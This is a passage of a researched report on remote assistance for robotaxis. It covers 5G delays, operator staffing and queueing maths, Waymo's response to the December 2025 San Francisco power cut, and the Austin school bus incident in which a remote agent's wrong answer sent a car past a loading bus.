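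The researchers calculated whether a 5G mast beside a highway could meet these targets. Common 5G settings give a fifth of the transmission time to the uplink. With those settings, a single vehicle needed 60 MHz of radio spectrum, compared with 30 MHz if the network divided its time evenly between uplink and downlink. The signal also weakens with distance from the mast, so it carries less data in the same time. With 30 MHz and the common settings, the video missed the target beyond about 550 metres from the mast, although the cell extended to 866 metres.

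Several vehicles using the mast at once soon overloaded it. With one remotely driven vehicle per kilometre in each lane, only a 100 MHz band with an even split had enough capacity. With two per kilometre, barely half of the video data arrived in time even on that band. Driverless cars tend to get stuck in groups, as when five Waymo cars followed another onto a closed freeway ramp in San Francisco. At 32 Mbps each, those six cars would have needed 192 Mbps.

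Lower-quality video removes much of this load on the network. One European trial worked with 4.5 Mbps from four cameras, and at that rate most of the modelled networks could support one vehicle per kilometre in each lane. However, the operator sees less detail. A blurred image may still show that a truck blocks the lane, but not whether someone is sitting in the truck.

In a model of the network, a control centre on the ordinary internet could not meet the delay target for commands. The radio link took only about 2 ms, but the internet connection took about 50 ms in the slowest 1 in 100,000 cases. The model leaves out image processing and human reaction time, so these results are a best case for a remote driver.

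### Rare long delays

Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, tested real networks in Minneapolis. They drove loops of 4 to 6 km about 70 times over six months, while phones in the vehicle sent recorded camera and lidar data to a nearby server. Average upload speeds on the three national networks ranged from 47 to 78 Mbps, compared with 263 to 570 Mbps for downloads. Those upload speeds are enough for four cameras on average, but not for raw lidar data, which needs 277 Mbps. Even after the researchers thinned out the lidar data, the median delay was two seconds. A list of detected objects, like the one in FleetAgent's messages, can give the operator a 3D view with much less data.

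Fezeu and colleagues then focused on T-Mobile's network. With lightly compressed video from the front camera, 29% of images took more than 100 ms to arrive and be ready for display. Stronger compression cut the share to about 0.5%. With three cameras, which an operator needs for turns and lane changes, the share was 13%.

Half a percent of an hour is about 18 seconds. An operator would hardly notice late images scattered one by one, but if they all came in a single block, the van could cross a junction while the operator was watching outdated images. The Minneapolis delays came in blocks. On one drive with three cameras, the upload speed collapsed, the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and the disruption lasted more than 30 seconds.

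Many of the long delays occurred during handovers, when the phone switched from one mast to another. The delay usually rose by about 86% during a handover and then fell to slightly below its earlier level. Some handovers caused delays of several seconds, and repeated handovers in quick succession were worse than a single one. When the vehicle turned corners, the phone sometimes switched to a new mast and back again within 15 seconds.

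The video software worsened the delay by keeping every image in order. When the network slowed down, new images queued behind old ones, so each was delayed more than the last. The operator could then see video that still moved naturally but was falling further behind events on the street. Commands were delayed much less because they are small. Their median delay was 17 ms, although more than a third missed the 20 ms target.

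### Ways to reduce the harm

The simplest remedy for a queue of old images is to discard them, because an operator needs the newest picture more than a complete recording. The software can also lower the image quality when the connection slows. Fezeu and colleagues found that WebRTC, a system for video calls that adjusts in this way, cut the median delay by about 30% compared with a system that didn't adjust, but it still reacted too slowly to sudden changes. The phone's radio data showed a problem well before the video software detected it, so software that used this data could lower the quality before a queue formed.

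A vehicle can also connect to more than one network. Krecht and colleagues recommend multipath TCP, which lets one data connection use several routes at once. If one route fails, the data can take another, and the software can send more traffic over the fastest one. This works well when the networks fail independently, for example when one company's nearest mast is behind a tall building and another's isn't. It helps less during a street festival, when customers of every network are sending videos, or in a power cut that disables all the local masts. Fezeu and colleagues say that using several networks and selectively dropping images help reduce long delays, but conclude that such measures can't fundamentally overcome the limits of today's 5G.

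Changes to the network itself can do more. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues recommend placing the computers that handle the commands close to the masts, which avoids the slow trip across the internet. This mainly helps if the control centre is also nearby, since commands from another continent would still have far to travel. A private network like the one in the Hungarian trial removes competition from phone users, but its owner has to build masts wherever the vehicles go. That is easier to justify for a port or a short shuttle route than for a whole city.

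Predictive displays change what the operator sees without reducing the delay. The software uses the vehicle's speed and the commands already on their way to draw an outline where the vehicle should be by now. At 10 mph with a picture 300 ms old, the outline would appear 1.3 metres ahead of the camera's position. The operator can steer by the outline and is less likely to overcorrect. The method is much less reliable for other road users, because the software has no commands from which to calculate their movements. It can only estimate whether a child will stop at the kerb, for example, and such estimates get worse as the delay grows. Khalil and Kwon did not test this kind of compensation, but propose their results as a baseline for doing so.

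None of these measures restores video in a tunnel or on a road without coverage. A company can map the gaps and keep its vehicles away from them, or have a vehicle request help with an unclear road closure before it enters a gap. Long truck routes have fewer alternative roads, so a truck has to be able to reach a safe stop without a connection.

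## How many vehicles one operator can serve

Even with a perfect connection, a vehicle has to wait for help if every operator is busy. The wait depends on how many operators are on duty, how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes. Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles a week.

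Dividing the 3,000 cars by the number of agents gives about 43 cars per agent. This overstates each agent's load, because some cars are always charging or in a workshop. Averaged over the week, the fleet drives about 23,800 miles every hour. If a car in service averages 16 mph, including stops, only about 1,500 cars are on the road at once, or 21 per agent. The 16 mph figure is an assumption, but at any plausible speed, a large part of the fleet is off the road at any given time.

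Measuring by mileage avoids this problem. With 70 agents on duty at all times, a 168-hour week has 11,760 agent-hours, so each agent-hour covers about 340 miles of driving, or 34 rides.

These figures also set a ceiling on how much help the cars can get. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, an agent who never paused would answer 120 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower because agents are sometimes idle, but the staffing figures are as consistent with one answer every 5 miles as with one every 100. The ceiling also depends on the handling time. Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, gives "a few tens of seconds" for a request, while Waymo told the Senate that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds". At 10 seconds, the ceiling would be about one answer per mile.

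The 70 agents are too few to be driving Waymo's cars remotely, since nobody can steer 21 cars at once. But their number doesn't prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input, because a car that got an answer every 3 miles would fit the same numbers. Human Progress quotes a commentator who draws both conclusions from the 70 agents.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, the number covered by its November recall. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, Waymo says it provides "over half a million" paid rides a week, up from 400,000. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. If it still had 70 on duty, each would serve 64 vehicles. It would need about 105 agents to return to 43 vehicles per agent.

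### How a queue forms

Telephone exchanges faced the same staffing problem a century ago. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how likely a caller was to find every line busy, and call centres still use his Erlang C formula to plan staffing.

The formula needs the arrival rate, the handling time and the number of operators, *n*. Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the load, *a*, which is the average number of operators busy at once. If 100 requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, *a* is 50. As long as *a* is smaller than *n*, the chance that a new request has to wait is

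P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + X)

where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

The terms before X are the relative likelihoods that 0, 1, 2 and so on operators are busy, and X is the relative likelihood that all of them are busy. The average wait, including requests that don't wait, is P(wait) × handling time / (n − a).

For 70 operators who take 30 seconds per request, the formula gives these results:

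| Requests per minute | Operators' time in use | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 0.5% | Under 0.1 s |
| 126 | 90% | 29% | 1 s |
| 133 | 95% | 57% | 5 s |
| 138 | 99% | 86% | 26 s |

Vehicles wait very little for an operator until operators are busy about 90% of the time. Between the last two rows, a rise of less than 4% in requests makes the average wait five times as long. A control room that seems comfortably staffed on an ordinary evening can therefore be close to the point where waits rise sharply.

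Cars wait much longer for a small group of operators than for a large one, even when both groups are equally busy. Seven operators with a tenth of the requests would also be busy 90% of the time, but a request would have a 72% chance of waiting, and the average wait would be 31 seconds. This matters because Waymo matches each request to an agent with the right certification. If only seven of the 70 agents could suggest a path, a car that needed one could be left waiting for one of those seven, even if dozens of other agents were free.

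Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, at a steady average rate, and stay in the queue until someone answers. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests themselves before anyone answers, so ordinary waits are probably shorter than those in the table. The independence assumption is a bigger problem because it fails in an emergency.

Once requests arrive faster than operators can answer them, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by the difference between the two rates. Seventy operators who each take 30 seconds per request clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140).

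Recovery is slow too. If requests then dropped back to 100 a minute, the operators could handle 40 extra requests a minute, so clearing the backlog would take 15 minutes. The surge could also reduce capacity. If crowded junctions took 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the 70 operators would clear only 93 requests a minute.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car also asks an operator to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later, explains that the company introduced this check out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

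In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) added that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent answers. A slow answer there left the car blocking the junction. In other situations a slow answer may do no harm, because the car keeps driving and usually resolves the question itself.

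The city filed its own account two months after the power cut. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) drew on the records of the fire department, the emergency dispatchers and the transit agency. The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
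| 3 pm | Waymo starts sending cars back to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A Waymo car blocks a fire crew on its way to a second fire, and a dispatcher calls the company |
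| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a city hearing in March that trouble with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The fire department's record from 2:20 pm supports her account, though it doesn't establish that the car at the substation was waiting for an operator.

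Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Several accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", nearly twice as many as were there. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. That percentage doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted, so it would include a car that stood in a junction for half an hour before driving off.

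Staff had to fetch the remaining cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two. The city's records show at least four cases in which first responders moved a car.

SFMTA counted 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car had blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers this a serious undercount because its staff were busy keeping services running. At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

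A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders, which emergency dispatchers called 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. This queue may have done more harm than the first, because the dispatchers knew which car was in front of an ambulance. Passengers had trouble as well. Transport Topics describes a man in a stationary car who tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

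### What caused the backlog

Waymo attributes the delays to a surge in confirmation requests, but the published numbers don't fully account for why 70 agents couldn't keep up. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had fallen within one hour and needed an answer, there would have been about 117 requests a minute, while 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request can clear 140. If each waiting car has only one request open at a time, the queue also can't exceed the number of cars in the fleet. Even with all 829 cars waiting at once, the agents would have needed about six minutes to reach the last one.

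So Waymo must have had fewer qualified agents available than its February figure suggests, or each request took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars sent many requests about other things. All three may be true. The agents were also helping cars in other cities. And according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, which could have made every session longer.

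Rides continued for 55 minutes after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back, which were too optimistic. Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since Waymo knew how its cars behaved at dark signals and the number of dark signals had been rising since noon.

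Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended rides, and the city's reports peaked during that period, between 6 pm and 8 pm. Some of these were probably late reports of earlier trouble, but a car returning to the depot also encounters traffic signals that are out, and can request remote help at each one.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that staff can react sooner. Staff can also now mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they ask for fewer confirmations. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems. At the hearing, Cooper said the company had improved its ability to add staff during a major incident, but couldn't say how many people it had hired. Waymo's representatives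 also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in service.

Marking a blacked-out district is probably the most effective of these changes because it resolves the same question for every car in the area, whereas extra staff would have to answer it hundreds of times. But it works only for a cause that Waymo has prepared for. After an earthquake, the cars would request help with rubble, cracked roads and fallen cables, and the right answer would differ from street to street.

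City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for the power cut. He is probably right about the queue, because an extra tenth of a second in each direction makes little difference to a wait of several minutes. Distance is even an advantage here, because an operator across the Pacific still has electricity when San Francisco doesn't. Waymo's own buildings in the area had lost power by mid-afternoon.

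### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo told the Senate that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage "to ensure adequate staffing". This works well when requests are independent. If they average 100 a minute, each with a separate cause such as a double-parked truck or a fallen branch, chance variations mostly cancel out. The number stays between 80 and 120 in about 95% of minutes and exceeds 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000, so 70 operators would be plenty.

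Requests that share a cause tend to arrive together instead of averaging out across the fleet. A power cut can lead hundreds of cars to request help within the same hour, and the average from previous Saturdays can't predict how many will. Stuck cars add to the demand, since a car waiting in a junction becomes an obstacle that the next car may need help with.

A pool of operators that serves several cities offers some protection against a surge in one of them. If San Francisco normally accounts for 25 of the 100 requests a minute, its requests would have to rise above 65 before the total passed 140. Sharing operators between cities doesn't help when something affects every city at once, such as a software update that makes all the cars more hesitant or a failure at the company's mobile network provider.

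A company can also limit the number of vehicles that might need help. Zoox told the Senate that it monitors its operators' workload in real time. When operators are overloaded, it can bring in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. None of the other companies' letters describes a link between operators' workload and the size of the service. A company has to reduce its service early, because cars that stop taking bookings are still on the road, as Waymo's were after 5:55 pm.

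Regulators could test for surges in advance. Matthew Wansley and his co-authors argue in a law review paper, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that robotaxi companies should have to take part in simulated emergencies. SFMTA made a similar request to the CPUC for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and exercises with city agencies. A simulation could measure how many requests a control room can clear per minute, a figure no company has published. CPUC staff looked into part of the issue while reviewing an application, when they asked Waymo for more information and received its procedures for rider safety during "operational disruptions", according to CPUC (2026).

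### Ratios elsewhere, and what operators cost

Cruise told CNBC in November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits, that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. On those figures, an operator would have been busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%). General Motors has since closed the service.

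According to a commentary in Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. This account is second-hand, and the required ratio does not measure operators' workload.

| | Vehicles per operator | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| China's former rule | 3 | A legal minimum of staff |
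| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars, by the company's own account |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | The whole fleet, including parked cars |
| Waymo, if half the fleet is on the road | 21 | Cars in service |

According to the last row, Waymo had only slightly more cars per operator in 2026 than Cruise had in 2023. Their cars may still have needed different amounts of help, because a company that wants short waits when requests surge will keep more operators than its average demand requires, which makes it look less efficient.

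Increasing the number of vehicles per operator saves a lot of money at first and then much less. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator costs $30 an hour including overheads, though about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where wages are lower. At 34 rides per agent-hour, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents a ride. With one operator for every three vehicles, Waymo would have needed 1,000 on duty, at a cost of $12.60 a ride. Moving from 3 vehicles per operator to 43 therefore decides whether a robotaxi service can make money, but moving from 43 to 86 would save only another 44 cents a ride. Vogt made a similar point about Cruise, writing that the cars already needed so little assistance that reducing it would not save much money.

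By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of agents on duty, so that they could clear 280 requests a minute, would add 88 cents to each ride. Keeping the extra agents on call would be cheaper, but they would have to be able to log in within minutes. Mahmood asked for this at the end of the hearing, saying that Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies".

### Shifts and breaks

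A company has to employ many more people than are on duty at any one time. Four companies, including Aurora, described their shifts in their letters to the Senate.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days in a row | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours in the daytime, including 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
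| Tesla | About 8½ hours, including 7½ at the desk, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, starting at 5 am, 1 pm or 9 pm | Agents log out when they need a break |

On May Mobility's schedule, someone who works five days a week spends about 34.6 hours actively at the desk. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week would take nearly five people, and staffing 70 desks would take about 340, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo says about 70 remote operators are on duty at any given time, so it probably employs several hundred in total, rather than the 70 that KQED reports.

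Remote operators can tire during a surge, when they have to understand one unfamiliar street after another without a pause. They can also tire on a quiet night, when they may have little to do for long stretches but must be alert within seconds of a request. Fixed breaks help with both, and May Mobility's are the most frequent of the four. Aurora's shifts are the longest, but its trucks have to be just as safe if nobody answers. This requirement limits the harm a tired operator can do by answering slowly, but not the harm from a wrong answer.

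Waymo lets agents log out whenever they feel tired, and its software then gives their work to someone else, which is easy because interactions are short. But agents have to judge their own tiredness, and a conscientious agent may be least willing to leave when hundreds of cars are waiting. If 14 of 70 agents took a break during a surge, capacity would fall from 140 requests a minute to 112.

The other safeguards rely on different people or tools to notice the problem. May Mobility's operators fill in a questionnaire before each shift, which asks whether they are well rested, and a manager also assesses them. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Aurora gives operators time off for fatigue and forbids retaliation against those who report it. Waymo has a programme to assess cognitive overload. The letters describe the companies' rules but not their results, so they don't show whether operators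 make more mistakes in the twelfth hour than in the seventh.

Companies also measure how fast operators work. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters because cutting the handling time from 30 seconds to 25 would raise the capacity of 70 agents from 140 requests a minute to 168. But operators who know they are being timed may look less carefully, so assessments have to give correctness substantial weight.

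### Which vehicle to help first

During a surge, the order in which operators answer requests can matter as much as the number of operators. In the worked example with 600 vehicles waiting, a car that blocks an ambulance would wait 4.3 minutes if it joined the back of the queue. If the software moved it to the front, it would wait only until the next operator finished, which happens about every 0.4 seconds with 70 operators taking 30 seconds per request. The other 600 vehicles would each wait less than half a second longer.

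It is hard to know which requests are urgent, because a car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power may not detect an ambulance stuck four vehicles behind it. On 20 December, the dispatchers knew which requests were urgent but were on hold, so a system for prioritizing requests would have needed someone to answer the hotline.

FleetAgent, the language-model system from Peng and colleagues, rates each vehicle's need for attention from 0 to 10 so that operators can see the most urgent first. A language model drafted the ratings for the training and test examples, and human annotators checked and corrected them. FleetAgent also writes explanations, which are meant to reduce what the researchers call the "context-switch cost", the time an operator needs to understand a new scene after leaving another. These explanations scored 16.8% higher than those of a general-purpose model on Lingo-Judge,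 an automatic grader of answers about driving.

The rating scale would have been of little use in the power cut, because it rates the danger in a vehicle's own plan, and the harm that evening came from what each car was blocking. A car waiting at a dark signal fits the scale's midpoint, 5, which means a plan that is safe but inefficient. Several hundred cars could have scored about 5 at once, including the one in front of the ambulance.

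FleetAgent would also need a lot of computing power in a surge. One processor handling one message at a time took 4.4 seconds per message, so a single pass through 829 cars would take about an hour. Peng and colleagues cut the working memory for each message to about a sixteenth of what the text version needed, so one processor with 40 gigabytes could hold roughly 18 messages at once instead of one. If each message still took 4.4 seconds, about 20 processors could rate every car every ten seconds. The researchers built and tested the system on recorded scenes, and did not measure whether it helps real operators clear a queue faster.

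Ranking vehicles one by one can also fail when they block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that pictures from the power cut show some robotaxis blocking others, so they may have to be cleared in a particular order. If five cars are lined up at a junction, answering the four at the back doesn't help until someone answers the first. By then the street may have changed, and the other four may need help again. An operator who saw the whole junction could release the cars from front to back and handle five requests in little more time than one.

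This would also change how software assigns work. Waymo's agents return to a common pool after each request, which keeps waits short in normal conditions, as the comparison between 70 operators and seven suggests, but means they have to understand a new scene each time. If that takes 10 of the 30 seconds, an operator who stayed with one junction might need only 20 seconds for each further car. Seventy operators could then clear 210 requests a minute, slightly more than the 200 that caused the backlog in the example.

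A dedicated operator may sit idle at a quiet junction while cars elsewhere wait. A person can also keep only so many vehicles in mind. The novices in Colley and colleagues' roadworks experiment struggled to draw paths for four cars at once, though trained staff might manage more. A company could use a common pool of operators on ordinary days and assign them to districts once an alert shows that requests from one area are rising.

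## When the operator gives wrong advice

Operators can give wrong answers even when they are available and the connection is good. In the best-documented example, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after an operator gave the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend safety measures but can't enforce them, is investigating.

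### The bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am on Monday 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

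A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video, it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The rest happened in this order:

1. Three vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
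3. Another vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.
6. The vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles broke Texas law by passing the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Nobody crashed.

Waymo had fixed a different school bus fault two months earlier, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles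 between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

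The violations continued, reaching 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. One of the Austin incidents, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

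On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is more informative about Austin than about most cities, because Austin's buses carry cameras that record offenders. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

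The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the findings may not appear until early 2027. The NTSB's account describes an operator's answer only for 12 January, and the public record doesn't show how many of the other cars had sent requests for help.

### What the car asked and what the agent could see

The question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could therefore mean that it was some other kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights, and the car couldn't tell which. Waymo could have split the question into "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?", with "can't tell" as a possible answer to each. An unsure agent could then have left the car waiting.

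The agent may also have been answering a different question, whether the car had to wait. An agent who wrongly thought that the turn lane excused oncoming traffic from stopping might then have answered "No". Asking only about the lights and the stop arm would have made this mistake less likely.

The stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the car, in good light. But vehicles passing between the car and the bus could have briefly hidden them, and an agent who only glanced at the video might have looked while the flashing lights were off. The NTSB account doesn't include what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked or whether the agent rewound the video.

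Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo had already met the Austin school district in December to discuss collecting data on school bus light patterns. The recordings could help improve the software, and remote agents could also practise on them.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises the possibility that the video was outdated. But a normal delay of a fraction of a second can't explain the operator's answer, because the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The video would have had to be many seconds old to show the bus before its stop arms came out, since the car had stopped and three vehicles had passed before the car requested help.

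The car's software had detected enough to stop. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that other vehicles driving past prompted the car to query the remote agent. The NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the software treated other drivers' lawbreaking as evidence against its own correct reading. The agent could see the same traffic on video and may have drawn the same wrong conclusion. The agent's answer would then have been a much weaker confirmation than it appeared, because both car and agent had relied on the same misleading evidence.

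Asking for help made things worse in this case. If the agent had not answered, the empty car might well have waited until the bus moved, a delay of perhaps a minute.

### Why the onboard check did not stop the car

The onboard check can stop a car from following a path into a cyclist. But the lane past the bus was apparently clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong with using it.

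The recall report shows the same gap. Waymo wrote that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people remained "fully functional" while the cars drove past stopped buses, but accepted that passing a bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying put. The law makes drivers wait so that nobody has to rely on quick braking when a child runs out from in front of the bus. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped at a school bus and then drove round its front, close to children getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) doesn't mention an operator, but the case shows that a car can find a path without a collision where it shouldn't drive.

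The software needs its own evidence to reject a false fact from the operator, but it requests help because that evidence is unclear. There would be little point in requesting help if the software rejected every answer that conflicted with its own assessment. But if it accepted every answer, a single human mistake would be enough to send the vehicle past a bus.

| Wrong advice | Evidence the car might have against it | Would a collision check stop the car? |
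|---|---|---|
| A path that crosses a cyclist's | The cyclist's position and speed | Yes, if the sensors detect the cyclist |
| "That object is an empty bag" | The object's shape and height | Only if the car still treats it as an obstacle |
| "The bus has no active signals" | Flashing lights, stop arms, children at the kerb | No, if the lane is clear |
| "The officer is waving you on" | The officer's raised hand | Only if someone is in the way |

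The November fix may have failed for the same reason. The fix made the car prioritize staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights over keeping out of the bus's way. That rule applies only while the software treats the lights as flashing. If the software accepted the agent's "No" as fact, the rule no longer applied, even if the fix was working as Waymo intended.

Software can treat an operator's answer as evidence and combine it with its own. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The odds that the bus is loading start at 9 to 1. An agent would wrongly say "No" to a loading bus 2% of the time and rightly say "No" to one with its signals off 98% of the time, so after a "No" the odds are

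(9 × 0.02) to (1 × 0.98) = 0.18 to 0.98

The chance that the bus is loading has fallen from 90% to about 16%. Suppose also that passing a loading bus carries a penalty of 500 units and waiting needlessly a penalty of 5, as in the earlier example of the double-parked truck. Passing then has an expected penalty of about 78 units and waiting about 4, so the car should stay where it is. Even if the software had started at 50%, a single "No" would leave a 2% chance that the bus was loading, and passing would still have the higher expected penalty, at 10 units compared with 5 for waiting.

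A "No" from a second agent would change the result. Starting again from 90%, the chance would fall to about 0.4% after two independent "No" answers. Passing would then have an expected penalty of about 2 units, less than the 5 for waiting. However, the answers are not independent if both agents watch the same unclear video or notice other cars driving past. Asking the second agent a different question, such as whether a stop arm was out, would give the car more information.

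A simpler rule would let the car act on a single answer that made it more cautious but require confirmation of any answer that made it less cautious. The car could stay behind an invisible line until its cameras detected the stop arms folding in or the bus driving away. A bus with a jammed stop arm might then hold the car up for a long time, but a senior agent could take over the question after a few minutes. That wait does little harm if the car is empty.

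### The assurances and how to test them

Six of the seven companies promised the Senate that their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice. Waymo wrote that its ADS "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe". Motional wrote that if its ADS detects a safety risk, such as an object in the planned path, the car will not proceed whatever the agent suggests. Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox made similar promises. Tesla made no such promise in its letter.

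Senator Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It does cast doubt on the broad promises to reject unsafe guidance, because the agent's "No" sent a car past a loading school bus. It isn't evidence against the narrower promise to reject a path that leads into an obstacle, because the agent supplied information rather than a path, and the car hit nothing. Waymo makes both kinds of promise in its letter, but the broad one covers only guidance that the ADS "deems" unsafe, so the ADS could still follow unsafe advice that it fails to recognise.

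Waymo has said little about the agent's answer. When the NTSB published its account on 3 March, the company told Reuters that it appreciated the board's work. Two weeks earlier, and five weeks after the incident, Waymo had declined to give the Senate a list of crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part, saying the information was confidential.

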